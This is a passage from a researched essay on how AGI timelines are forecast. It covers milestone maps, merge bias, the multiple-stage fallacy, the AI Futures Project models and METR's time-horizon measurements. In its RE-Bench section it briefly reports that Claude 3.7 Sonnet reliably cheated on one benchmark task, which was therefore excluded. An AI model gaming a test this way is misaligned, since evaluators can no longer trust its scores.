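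The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) approached the question from the other side. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, used interviews, a literature review and a workshop to identify what stopped AI, as of September 2025, from automating most intellectual work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* explains that most of the interviewees thought scaling language models would be enough for AGI. They still saw several kinds of barrier:

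- tasks whose results are hard to check;
- tasks that take people a long time;
- messy environments, such as a small vending business that Anthropic's Claude ran without making a profit;
- reliability;
- learning on the job;
- original insight.

Some of the interviewees thought AGI impossible without continual learning (milestone A), so it appears on the lists of two groups that mostly disagree about scaling. That makes it more worth watching than the table of visions suggests. The groups may still expect it to be achieved in different ways. AISI mentions both longer inputs, which fit the scaling vision, and methods that let a model change its own parameters.

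Some of these barriers have since weakened. Most interviewees called the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. Genewein and colleagues report that, about a year later, AI had constructed a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and had generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. These results remove much of the barrier in mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about subjects where nobody can check an answer quickly.

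No later survey appears to have repeated AAAI's question. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) used expert views and other evidence to write scenarios for the OECD in which progress to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They found all four plausible, so experts in 2026 were evidently still far from agreeing on one vision.

### The same milestones with different dates for AGI

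Suppose two forecasters agree on the wording of all five milestones, the arrows between them and the dates. They expect A in 2028, B in 2029, C in 2030 and E in 2032, but D only in 2038, because robots take a long time to build and test. They also both define AGI as covering only intellectual work.

The first forecaster thinks AGI requires only E, because an AI that can run a research programme will soon find whatever else is missing. The second thinks it requires both D and E. This forecaster expects AI researchers to find better ways to learn, but thinks a system needs experience of the physical world to acquire common sense. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI makes a similar argument about common sense. Of those who answered its questions, 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research, which is a weaker claim than that AGI needs a body.

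If AGI arrives in the same year as the last milestone it requires, their forecasts are as follows.

| What happens | AGI requires only E | AGI requires D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Both milestones arrive as expected | 2032 | 2038 |
| D arrives early, in 2031 | 2032 | 2032 |
| E arrives late, in 2036 | 2036 | 2038 |

The two forecasters' dates for AGI differ by six years, although they agree about every milestone. An early success in home robotics should bring the second forecast forward by six years and leave the first unchanged, while a four-year delay to automated research should change only the first. If they compared only their dates for AGI, each might think the other was ignoring the evidence.

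Events after 2032 could settle this disagreement, but more milestone forecasts would not. If AI ran research programmes and soon did most intellectual work without any robot reaching D, the second forecaster would be wrong about the need for a body. If several years of automated research brought little progress outside the laboratory, the first forecaster would have to reconsider. This test works because neither forecaster counts housework as part of AGI.

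Real disagreements about how AGI will arrive can be hard to resolve. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A workshop can reveal the reasons by asking each participant to estimate a date for each milestone and, separately, to say which milestones their vision of AGI requires.

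## Turning a map into arrival dates

Workshop participants can probably say more about the next few years of work on memory than about when AI will run a research programme, which they may do little more than guess. Gruetzemacher designed judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) to use this near-term knowledge. People forecast only the nearest technologies on a map, and a computer calculates dates for the later ones from the links between technologies.

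### Judgmental distillation mapping

"Distillation" means reducing a large body of material to a small map, usually of 6 to 20 technologies. The procedure has five main steps.

1. The forecasters gather trends, survey results, interviews and scenarios. A map from an AGI-SNM workshop can be one of these inputs.
2. They break the material into pieces that an expert can absorb, and write questions to suit each expert. The experts comment on the scenarios and forecasts and on how they relate to one another.
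3. The forecasters combine the answers into one map, with arrows for the links that the experts consider real.
4. They obtain forecasts for the first-order technologies, which are the ones near enough for existing methods to handle.
5. A computer uses those forecasts and the experts' judgements about the links to calculate when the later technologies will arrive.

For the fourth step, forecasters can use surveys, the Delphi technique, prediction markets, superforecasters or trends. Gruetzemacher reports that prediction markets did better than Delphi on simple short-term questions, while Delphi suited a wider range of questions, including more uncertain ones. Some studies have found statistical methods more accurate than the alternatives for forecasting technology, especially computers and autonomous systems, but researchers disagree. Forecasters who use a trend also have to judge how long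 it will last. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published a trendline showing that the computation used to train major AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Experts generally expected the trend to last at least another ten years, while critics argued that costs were rising too fast for it to last long.

Any method must produce a probability for each possible date, because the fifth step is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer randomly draws a date for every first-order technology according to those probabilities, then follows the arrows to get dates for everything else, including AGI. After 10,000 runs, the estimated probability of AGI by 2035 is the share of runs in which it arrived by then. The AI Futures Project also uses simulations for its forecasts.

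With that many runs, chance variation in the draws changes a probability by only about half a percentage point. More runs would not reduce the more important errors, which are in the inputs.

The 2019 paper includes a map with dated probability curves, but Gruetzemacher assigned the input distributions at random and says the figure only illustrates what JDM could produce. The figure is therefore not evidence about when AGI or anything else on the map will arrive, or about whether the method works.

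JDM also needs many experts and preferably a team of forecasters. Gruetzemacher suggests repeating it perhaps once a year, with each round helping to choose the questions for the next. The forecasters have a lot of discretion in how they split up the material and combine the answers, so two teams with the same experts could produce different maps. The map covers only technology. Planners add political, economic and social factors afterwards, when they write scenarios around the dates.

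### Rules for the arrows

Gruetzemacher only outlines the calculation, so a forecaster has to decide what the computer should do at each arrow. Three simple rules cover most cases. Let T(j) be milestone j's arrival date, and let L(j) be the time from when its prerequisites are in place until it arrives.

- In a chain, where j follows a single prerequisite i, durations add up: T(j) = T(i) + L(j).
- If j needs all of its prerequisites, the clock starts when the last one arrives: T(j) = the latest of T(1), …, T(k), plus L(j).
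- If j needs any one of them, the clock starts when the first one arrives: T(j) = the earliest of T(1), …, T(k), plus L(j).

Eth's formula for high-level machine intelligence combines the last two rules, because each pathway needs both hardware and software but any one pathway is enough.

On the example map, lasting memory (A) leads to month-long projects (B) and then to automated research (E). It also leads to learning a job from a few examples (C) and then to robots in unfamiliar homes (D). Suppose one run draws 2028 for A, then one year from A to B, two from A to C, three from B to E and eight from C to D. B arrives in 2029, C in 2030, E in 2032 and D in 2038. If the next run draws 2031 for A and the same durations, all five milestones come three years later. D and E tend to be early or late together because they both depend on A, and the simulation reproduces this without a separate rule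 for it.

The chain rule assumes that A is necessary for B, but on this map A only helps. A forecaster can represent that help as a change of speed. Suppose B would take four years without A, and A doubles the speed of the remaining work. If A arrives after two years, the remaining two years of work take only one, so B takes three years in total. The experts must then estimate how long B would take without A and how much A would speed it up, and they may have little basis for the second estimate.

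Experts can also misinterpret L(j). Companies won't wait for month-long projects to succeed before they start automating research, so much of the work on E may be complete when B arrives. If asked "How long will E take?", an expert might give the length of the whole effort, say six years, when only one year would remain after B. Adding six years to the date of B would count five of them twice. It is safer to ask, "If B happened tomorrow, how much longer would E take?"

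### When several paths meet

Forecasters who skip the simulation and put the average duration into each rule will get the right average for a chain, but generally not for the other two rules.

Suppose D and E each take either two or six years from today, with equal probability and independently of each other. Each takes four years on average, and the four possible combinations are equally likely.

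| D takes | E takes | Years until both have arrived | Years until either has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average: 4 | Average: 4 | Average: 5 | Average: 3 |

If AGI needs both milestones, it takes five years on average, because one slow milestone is enough to delay it. If either milestone is enough, it takes three years on average. Using the average of four years for each milestone would give four years in both cases, which is a year too early if AGI needs both and a year too late if it needs only one.

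The size of the error depends on how the two durations are correlated. If D and E always take the same time, perhaps because both depend on one invention, they take either two years or six, and the average is four whether both are needed or only one. If they instead required the same engineers, so that one was always fast and the other slow, needing both would always take six years and needing either would always take two. The individual forecasts for D and E are identical in all these versions, so asking forecasters about each milestone separately would not show which version is right.

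A longer list makes the effect stronger. With five independent milestones of this kind, reaching all five takes almost 5.9 years on average, while reaching any one takes just over 2.1. The date therefore depends partly on which obstacles and routes the participants thought of. A group that listed every obstacle but only one route would get a later date than a group that listed many alternative routes, even if they agreed about how hard each item was.

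The Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) is a project-scheduling method that came out of US Navy planning in the late 1950s. A planner gives each task an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration, and usually computes an average as (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6. The planner then estimates when the project will finish from the path with the longest total. This overlooks the chance that another path, a little shorter on average, will take longest, a problem project managers have known about for decades.

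By 1964, *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* had examined the size and direction of the method's errors. In 1966, *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* described a real project whose manager seemed very likely to finish on time but was actually very unlikely to. The bias is considerable when a network has several parallel paths with similar average durations and large uncertainties. The Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis* gives a small example with three parallel paths. A calculation with one fixed duration per task gives 17 days, PERT gives 21, and a simulation gives an average of 24.

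Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) still warn about this, and they call it merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* explains that any path into a merge point can determine its date, because the merge point isn't reached until the last path is finished.

A map of AGI has several paths, similar dates and enormous uncertainty, the features that made PERT's forecasts too early. But AGI might also have several rival designs in development at once, any of which would be enough, which is rare for a bridge or a missile. Alternative routes make the expected arrival date earlier, so the history of PERT doesn't show that AGI forecasts must be too early. Whether a forecast is too early or too late depends on how many "all" and "any" junctions the map has, and where they are.

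Simulation avoids the error from averaging because it finds the latest or earliest date within each run before averaging across runs. It can also handle disagreement about which milestones AGI requires, which depends on a person's vision of AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI needs only E, arriving in 2032, and a 40% chance that it also needs D, arriving in 2038. The simulation can pick one of these visions at the start of each run, using those probabilities. The average arrival date is then about the middle of 2034, when AGI arrives under neither vision, so it would be better to publish the two peaks, 2032 and 2038, than the average.

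### Ten steps in a row

Forecasters often ask the simpler question of whether every step on a list will happen by a certain year, and answer it by multiplying the steps' probabilities. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

The chance of completing all ten steps depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, with a 98% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 62% chance. In an easy world, for example, larger training runs might keep improving memory, planning and robotics together. Each step taken alone still has an 80% chance, the average of the two. But all ten succeed about 82% of the time in an easy world and less than 1% of the time in a hard one, so the overall chance is about 41%, compared with about 11% if the steps were independent.

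The correct rule for multiplying uses conditional probabilities:

P(all ten steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 10, given steps 1 to 9)

In the mixed case, success at one step is evidence that the world is easy, so the next step becomes more likely.

| Step | Chance, given that all earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 10 | 97% |

The product of all ten conditional chances is the same 41%. To reach that figure, a forecaster would have to say that the tenth step is 97% likely if the other nine happen, although it is only 80% likely on present evidence. Many people would hesitate to give 97% for anything about AGI, and if they gave 80% for every step, the product would again be 11%.

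Success at one step can also make another less likely. If robotics and automated research compete for the same money and chips, for example, multiplying their separate chances overstates the chance that both succeed. In AI, shared causes such as computing power and investment seem to matter more than competition between steps, but this is a judgement about AI rather than a rule of probability.

### The estimate of 0.4% by 2043

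In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a chain of ten steps to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who had trained as a semiconductor physicist, was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the estimate for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy and used the contest's demanding definition, under which transformative AGI can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They took this to mean less than $25 an hour. They gave each step a probability of happening by 2043, assuming the earlier steps happen.

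| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
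| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The chance that all five technical steps succeed is about 1%, and the five possible disasters reduce that by a little more than 60%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still expected astonishing progress in AI. They thought less demanding kinds of AGI were far more likely by 2043, and gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100.

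They acknowledged that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that theirs was fair because its steps were general enough to cover many routes and its probabilities were conditional. For instance, they considered how fast people would build chip factories in a world already on its way to transformative AGI. Sanders said that without that condition, their figure for chips and power would have been much lower than 46%. They also set the risks of war and regulation higher for such a world.

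Critics were unconvinced about the routes, because better performance on one step can make up for worse performance on another. Very efficient algorithms would need fewer chips, and a very capable AI might get useful work out of mediocre robots. One critic compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average at 1 in 32, as if each of the five had to be above average. The right answer is 1 in 2 if the quantities are symmetrically distributed. Sanders replied that multiplying conditional probabilities does not make this mistake, and that the third step, on running costs, already allowed for AI far more efficient than the brain. The critic accepted that the third step accounted for much of this, but then could not see what the first two were for.

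That complaint is partly about wording. The critic asked whether 60% for "algorithms" meant algorithms that would work with unlimited computing power or with a realistic amount. Sanders answered that it meant a realistic amount of time and computing. But the third step also concerns how much computing AGI needs, so the boundary between the two steps is unclear, and two people could give different probabilities without disagreeing about AI.

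The sharpest objection to the conditional probabilities concerned war. A conflict over Taiwan could derail AGI because so much of the world's advanced chip production is there. But the estimate for war is conditional on the fifth step, which assumes a massive expansion of chip production that would probably have spread the factories around. Sanders called this a great criticism and said that their figure might rely too much on where factories are now. The objection is correct, but raising the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 90% would alone increase the total only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

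The list also includes five kinds of bad luck but no good luck. Another critic added three events that could put progress back on track: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligent AI that supplies the missing breakthroughs, and an economic boom that brings more money into the field. If each has an independent 5% chance, at least one happens about 14% of the time. If any one of them were enough on its own, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each, the total would be about 3%.

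This correction is probably too generous, as the critic partly admitted. On Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers, a world that is off course by 2043 is often off by decades, and a race or a boom might not make up that much time. But Sanders agreed that they had not given these scenarios their own probability, and that someone who did would get much higher odds. That is a serious gap in a method meant to cover many routes, because three events at 1% each affect the answer far more than the whole argument about Taiwan.

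Sanders suggested that the main disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself, which corresponds to milestone E on the example map, and the first critic agreed. If AI takes over research and development, then algorithms, running costs and robots all improve for the same reason, so the first five steps would tend to succeed or fail together. Raising the probability of each of those five to 80% would bring the overall probability to about 12%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that anything above 10% needed unreasonably high inputs, but someone who expects automated research well before 2043 might consider 80% low.

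### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several critics called the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, had described in a 2016 Facebook post about an election. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of 1.6%.

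When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky saw three mistakes people tend to make when they multiply the probabilities of stages.

- They use the probability that each stage has today, when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have succeeded. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes the mind less than living through one.
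- They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, so that some of the stages are optional.
- They prefer middling probabilities. With enough stages, almost anything then looks unlikely, and a person who wants it to look unlikely has a reason to add more.

Yudkowsky worked out that the markets' 74% required about 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other. Those figures would have sounded overconfident in a list of stages, especially to readers who had learned to distrust high probabilities. The problem is worse in a longer list. If the true chance of completing ten stages is 90%, the stages must average about 99% each, but a forecaster who never gives any stage more than 90% can't get a total higher than 35%.

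Yudkowsky advised people not to reason in this way at all, and called a blog post by Jeff Kaufman an especially bad example. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that the post's probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that the alternative routes to revival were too unlikely to matter. Kaufman had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough. The first version of the estimate did have one of the faults on Yudkowsky's list, because it contained so many categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of causing failure. Kaufman later cut them down.

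Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that breaking a plan into steps makes people think about each one. This helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own projects to go better than similar projects have. Businesses estimate the share of website visitors who will become customers by multiplying the shares who get through each stage, which Kaufman said works better than guessing the total. Kaufman also argued that two examples of failure were too few to show that the method usually fails. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, a former forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

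The comparison with websites is of limited use because forecasters of AGI have no past cases to count. A shop can use its records of thousands of visitors to measure the conditional probability that someone pays after putting something in the basket, whereas AGI forecasters have to imagine the conditions. The tournament is better evidence because its forecasters dealt with events that had not happened before. However, one person's recollection doesn't establish how accurate their multiplied estimates were, and tournament questions usually concern the near future.

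A comment on a repost of Yudkowsky's piece shows how hard the conditioning is, even for someone who is trying to do it. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later ways to fail less likely. The commenter doubted that anybody could make all those adjustments across about 30 probabilities.

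So "fallacy" is too strong a word for the multiplication, which is correct whenever the conditional probabilities are. Yudkowsky's warning is still useful for maps of AGI, where steps share causes, alternatives are easy to miss, and nobody can check the numbers for years.

Forecasters can just as easily overestimate the chance of AGI by treating related routes as independent. Ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten depend on the same assumption about computing power, the true figure could be close to 10%. Someone who wanted AGI to look near could keep adding routes, just as a sceptic could keep adding stages to make it look distant.

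A group can check for both errors by estimating the same probability in more than one way. Its members could guess the probability directly before they see the map, multiply the probabilities of their ten steps, then group the steps into three larger ones and multiply again. If the ten steps give 2% and the three give 20%, the estimates are inconsistent, since both lists describe the same event. The members would then go back to the steps they had merged and ask what each would look like if the earlier ones had already happened. For the steps in the easy and hard worlds above, they would first estimate the chance of each kind of world, then the chance of each step within it.

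## Milestone chains with dates in current use

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, publishes dates for a chain of milestones from automated coding to superintelligence. The chain follows the automated-research vision of AGI, so on the example map it would pass through E (a research programme) but not D (a robot in unfamiliar homes).

### From automated coder to superintelligence

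The group has used five main milestones since 2025.

- Superhuman coder (SC): Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, required an AI that could do any coding task in AI research. Using 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.
- Automated Coder (AC): the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a somewhat easier milestone, and it replaced the superhuman coder in later forecasts.
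- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work. This is the group's version of AGI.
- Superintelligence (ASI): an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

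A company with 100 research engineers would need 3,000 agents to meet the first definition. If it hired another 100 engineers, it would need 6,000, even though the AI would be no different. The Automated Coder definition avoids this problem because it depends on what the company would rather give up. But companies are unlikely to dismiss their engineers as an experiment, so outsiders have to infer this preference from staff surveys and productivity measures.

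### Benchmarks and gaps

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. In the first, they extended the trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. In the second, called "benchmarks and gaps", they estimated when AI would max out a particular test and then added time for everything the test leaves out. Lifland gave the second method significantly more weight.

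The test was RE-Bench, a set of realistic engineering problems from AI research, each with an automatic score. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because models could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI scored about 0.6. They counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which would beat about 95% of human attempts. A curve fitted to past record scores reached that level in 2026. The simulation used the forecasters' own ranges instead of using the curve directly, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

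An AI that saturates RE-Bench still has to cross seven gaps. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied outside estimates.

| Gap | What the AI can do once it has crossed the gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete software projects that take people about a month, 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
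| Engineering complexity | Do so in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Do so from a vague description, with no tests to check its work against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
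| Anything else | Meet the full definition of a superhuman coder | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Each milestone repeats the one before it and adds a difficulty, so the AI has to cross the gaps in order.

The forecasters had data for the time-horizon and cost gaps but made rougher estimates for the others. For feedback loops, Jurkovic looked at how far AI lagged on messy tasks compared with tidy ones, and found delays of about 15 months for short tasks and 7 months for long ones. Lifland made a chain of guesses and asked a language model to combine them, which gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months. FutureSearch gave a much longer estimate because it worried that without clear feedback an AI would need good memory and planning to keep up with what dozens of colleagues want.

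Each run of the simulation goes through the following steps:

1. Draw a date for the saturation of RE-Bench.
2. Draw a size for each gap. The draws are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.7, so a run with one large gap tends to have others.
3. Add the gaps together to get the total in months of progress at the 2024 pace.
4. Convert the total into calendar time, letting progress accelerate as AI does more of the research. Growth in computing power halves from 2029, and human-driven progress also slows if no superhuman coder has arrived by about 2028.
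5. Subtract between a week and six months, because companies have better models internally than the public ones that forecasters can test.

The fourth step can roughly halve the forecast time. Lifland's median gaps add up to 42.5 months. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power. The overall pace would therefore rise to 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 = 4.75 times that of 2024. If it rose smoothly from about 1.1 times at saturation, the 42.5 months of progress would take about 20 months.

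That example leaves out the long upper tails of the estimates. Lifland's range for feedback loops has a median of 6 months but an average of about 21, so adding medians gives too short a total. The full simulation, using Lifland's inputs, gave a median of December 2028 and an 80% range from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027, and FutureSearch's was 2032. After considering factors outside the models, Lifland settled on 2030, Jurkovic on 2028 and FutureSearch on 2033. In a note later added to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

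### Criticism of the 2025 models

The most detailed criticism came in 2025 from a blogger who writes as titotal. Much of it concerned "superexponential" growth, in which time horizons double faster and faster. Lifland gave this a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%. The simulation modeled it by making each doubling take 10% less time than the last.

The choice of curve can outweigh everything else in the time-horizon method. Lifland started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and the median requirement for a superhuman coder was ten work-years, or 20,000 hours. That is a gap of about 16 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else speeds up progress, the results are as follows.

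| Each doubling takes | Time to reach ten work-years |
|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 14 years |
| As long as the last | 6.1 years |
| 10% less time than the last | 3.1 years |

On the fastest curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting length. An AI that started with a horizon of 15 milliseconds would reach ten work-years less than seven months after one that started at 15 minutes, a horizon 60,000 times longer. The forecast on this curve therefore barely depends on how capable AI is today, which is a serious problem, and titotal also thought that past data gave the curve little support.

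Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, since the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects. A revised version of the model made superexponential growth more likely as horizons lengthen. This answers the point about milliseconds, but the forecast still depends on a judgement about horizons that no AI had yet reached. The forecasters also defended publishing a flawed model if it was the least bad one available, because others could then see the reasoning, criticise it and build on it.

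Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson. The median for benchmarks and gaps moved from December 2028 to March 2030, and the median for time horizons moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which alone added 8 months to one forecast and 13 to the other. AI had hardly changed in that month, so these shifts roughly show how much the dates depended on modelling choices.

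*Comments on AI 2027* raises a different objection, that people are bad at knowing in advance which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones on their list. One participant in the same discussion replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI, but accepted chess as a warning, since people once thought it would require general intelligence. The model does include a row for unlisted gaps, to which Lifland assigned 5.5 months and FutureSearch 14.7. It is hard to see what evidence could show which estimate was closer.

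### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced both methods with a single model that runs from the present to superintelligence. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software, and estimates how much of it each milestone requires, rather than adding up a list of gaps. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated.

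The model still used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, so the disagreement over curves applied to it too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the new model has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper proposes a model with eight parameters. This makes it easier to see where a date comes from, though the simpler model could still be wrong about what it leaves out.

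The forecast moved earlier again. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve for each model to show how its success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes 50%.

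AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the AIs METR had tested by early 2025 were about five times as fast as people.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

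These figures suggest a date for milestone B in the worked example, the completion of month-long projects. METR counts a month of work as 160 hours, which is a little over two and a half doublings from 27 hours. At the current rate, a model would reach that length in about August 2027. But the checkable version of B requires an 80% success rate, and METR found in 2025 that horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as at 50%. If that still holds, the date becomes May 2028. Even that is probably too early, because B covers several occupations and consists mostly of work that a computer cannot check.

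The November post found capabilities "getting harder to measure" as they improved. METR had also included work that requires judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is a large part of research, so these results matter more for the Superhuman AI Researcher than for the Automated Coder.

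Long tasks are also scarce, and their lengths are more often guessed than measured, as a METR staff member explains in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes 13 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be biased if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks,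 but the public data don't allow a test of this.

Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast early growth may have come from crossing this range. Outside it, however, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, which gives some support to using the measure for longer tasks.

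The comparison most damaging to forecasts based on these horizons comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap with OpenAI's figure grew between June and October. A constant ratio of 33 would delay a forecast by about 18 months at the current doubling rate, but a growing ratio would mean that the trend itself was too fast. Part of the difference may come from how each company measures success, since neither company used METR's tasks.

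### The August 2026 update

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on revenue at the leading AI company and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

They preferred uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so a simple version of the calculation extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

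Nobody has measured current uplift well. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave a factor of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who found AI very useful were less willing to join an experiment that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. With 1.04 as the starting value and the other two numbers unchanged, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

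All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo noted that progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027. But the same people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

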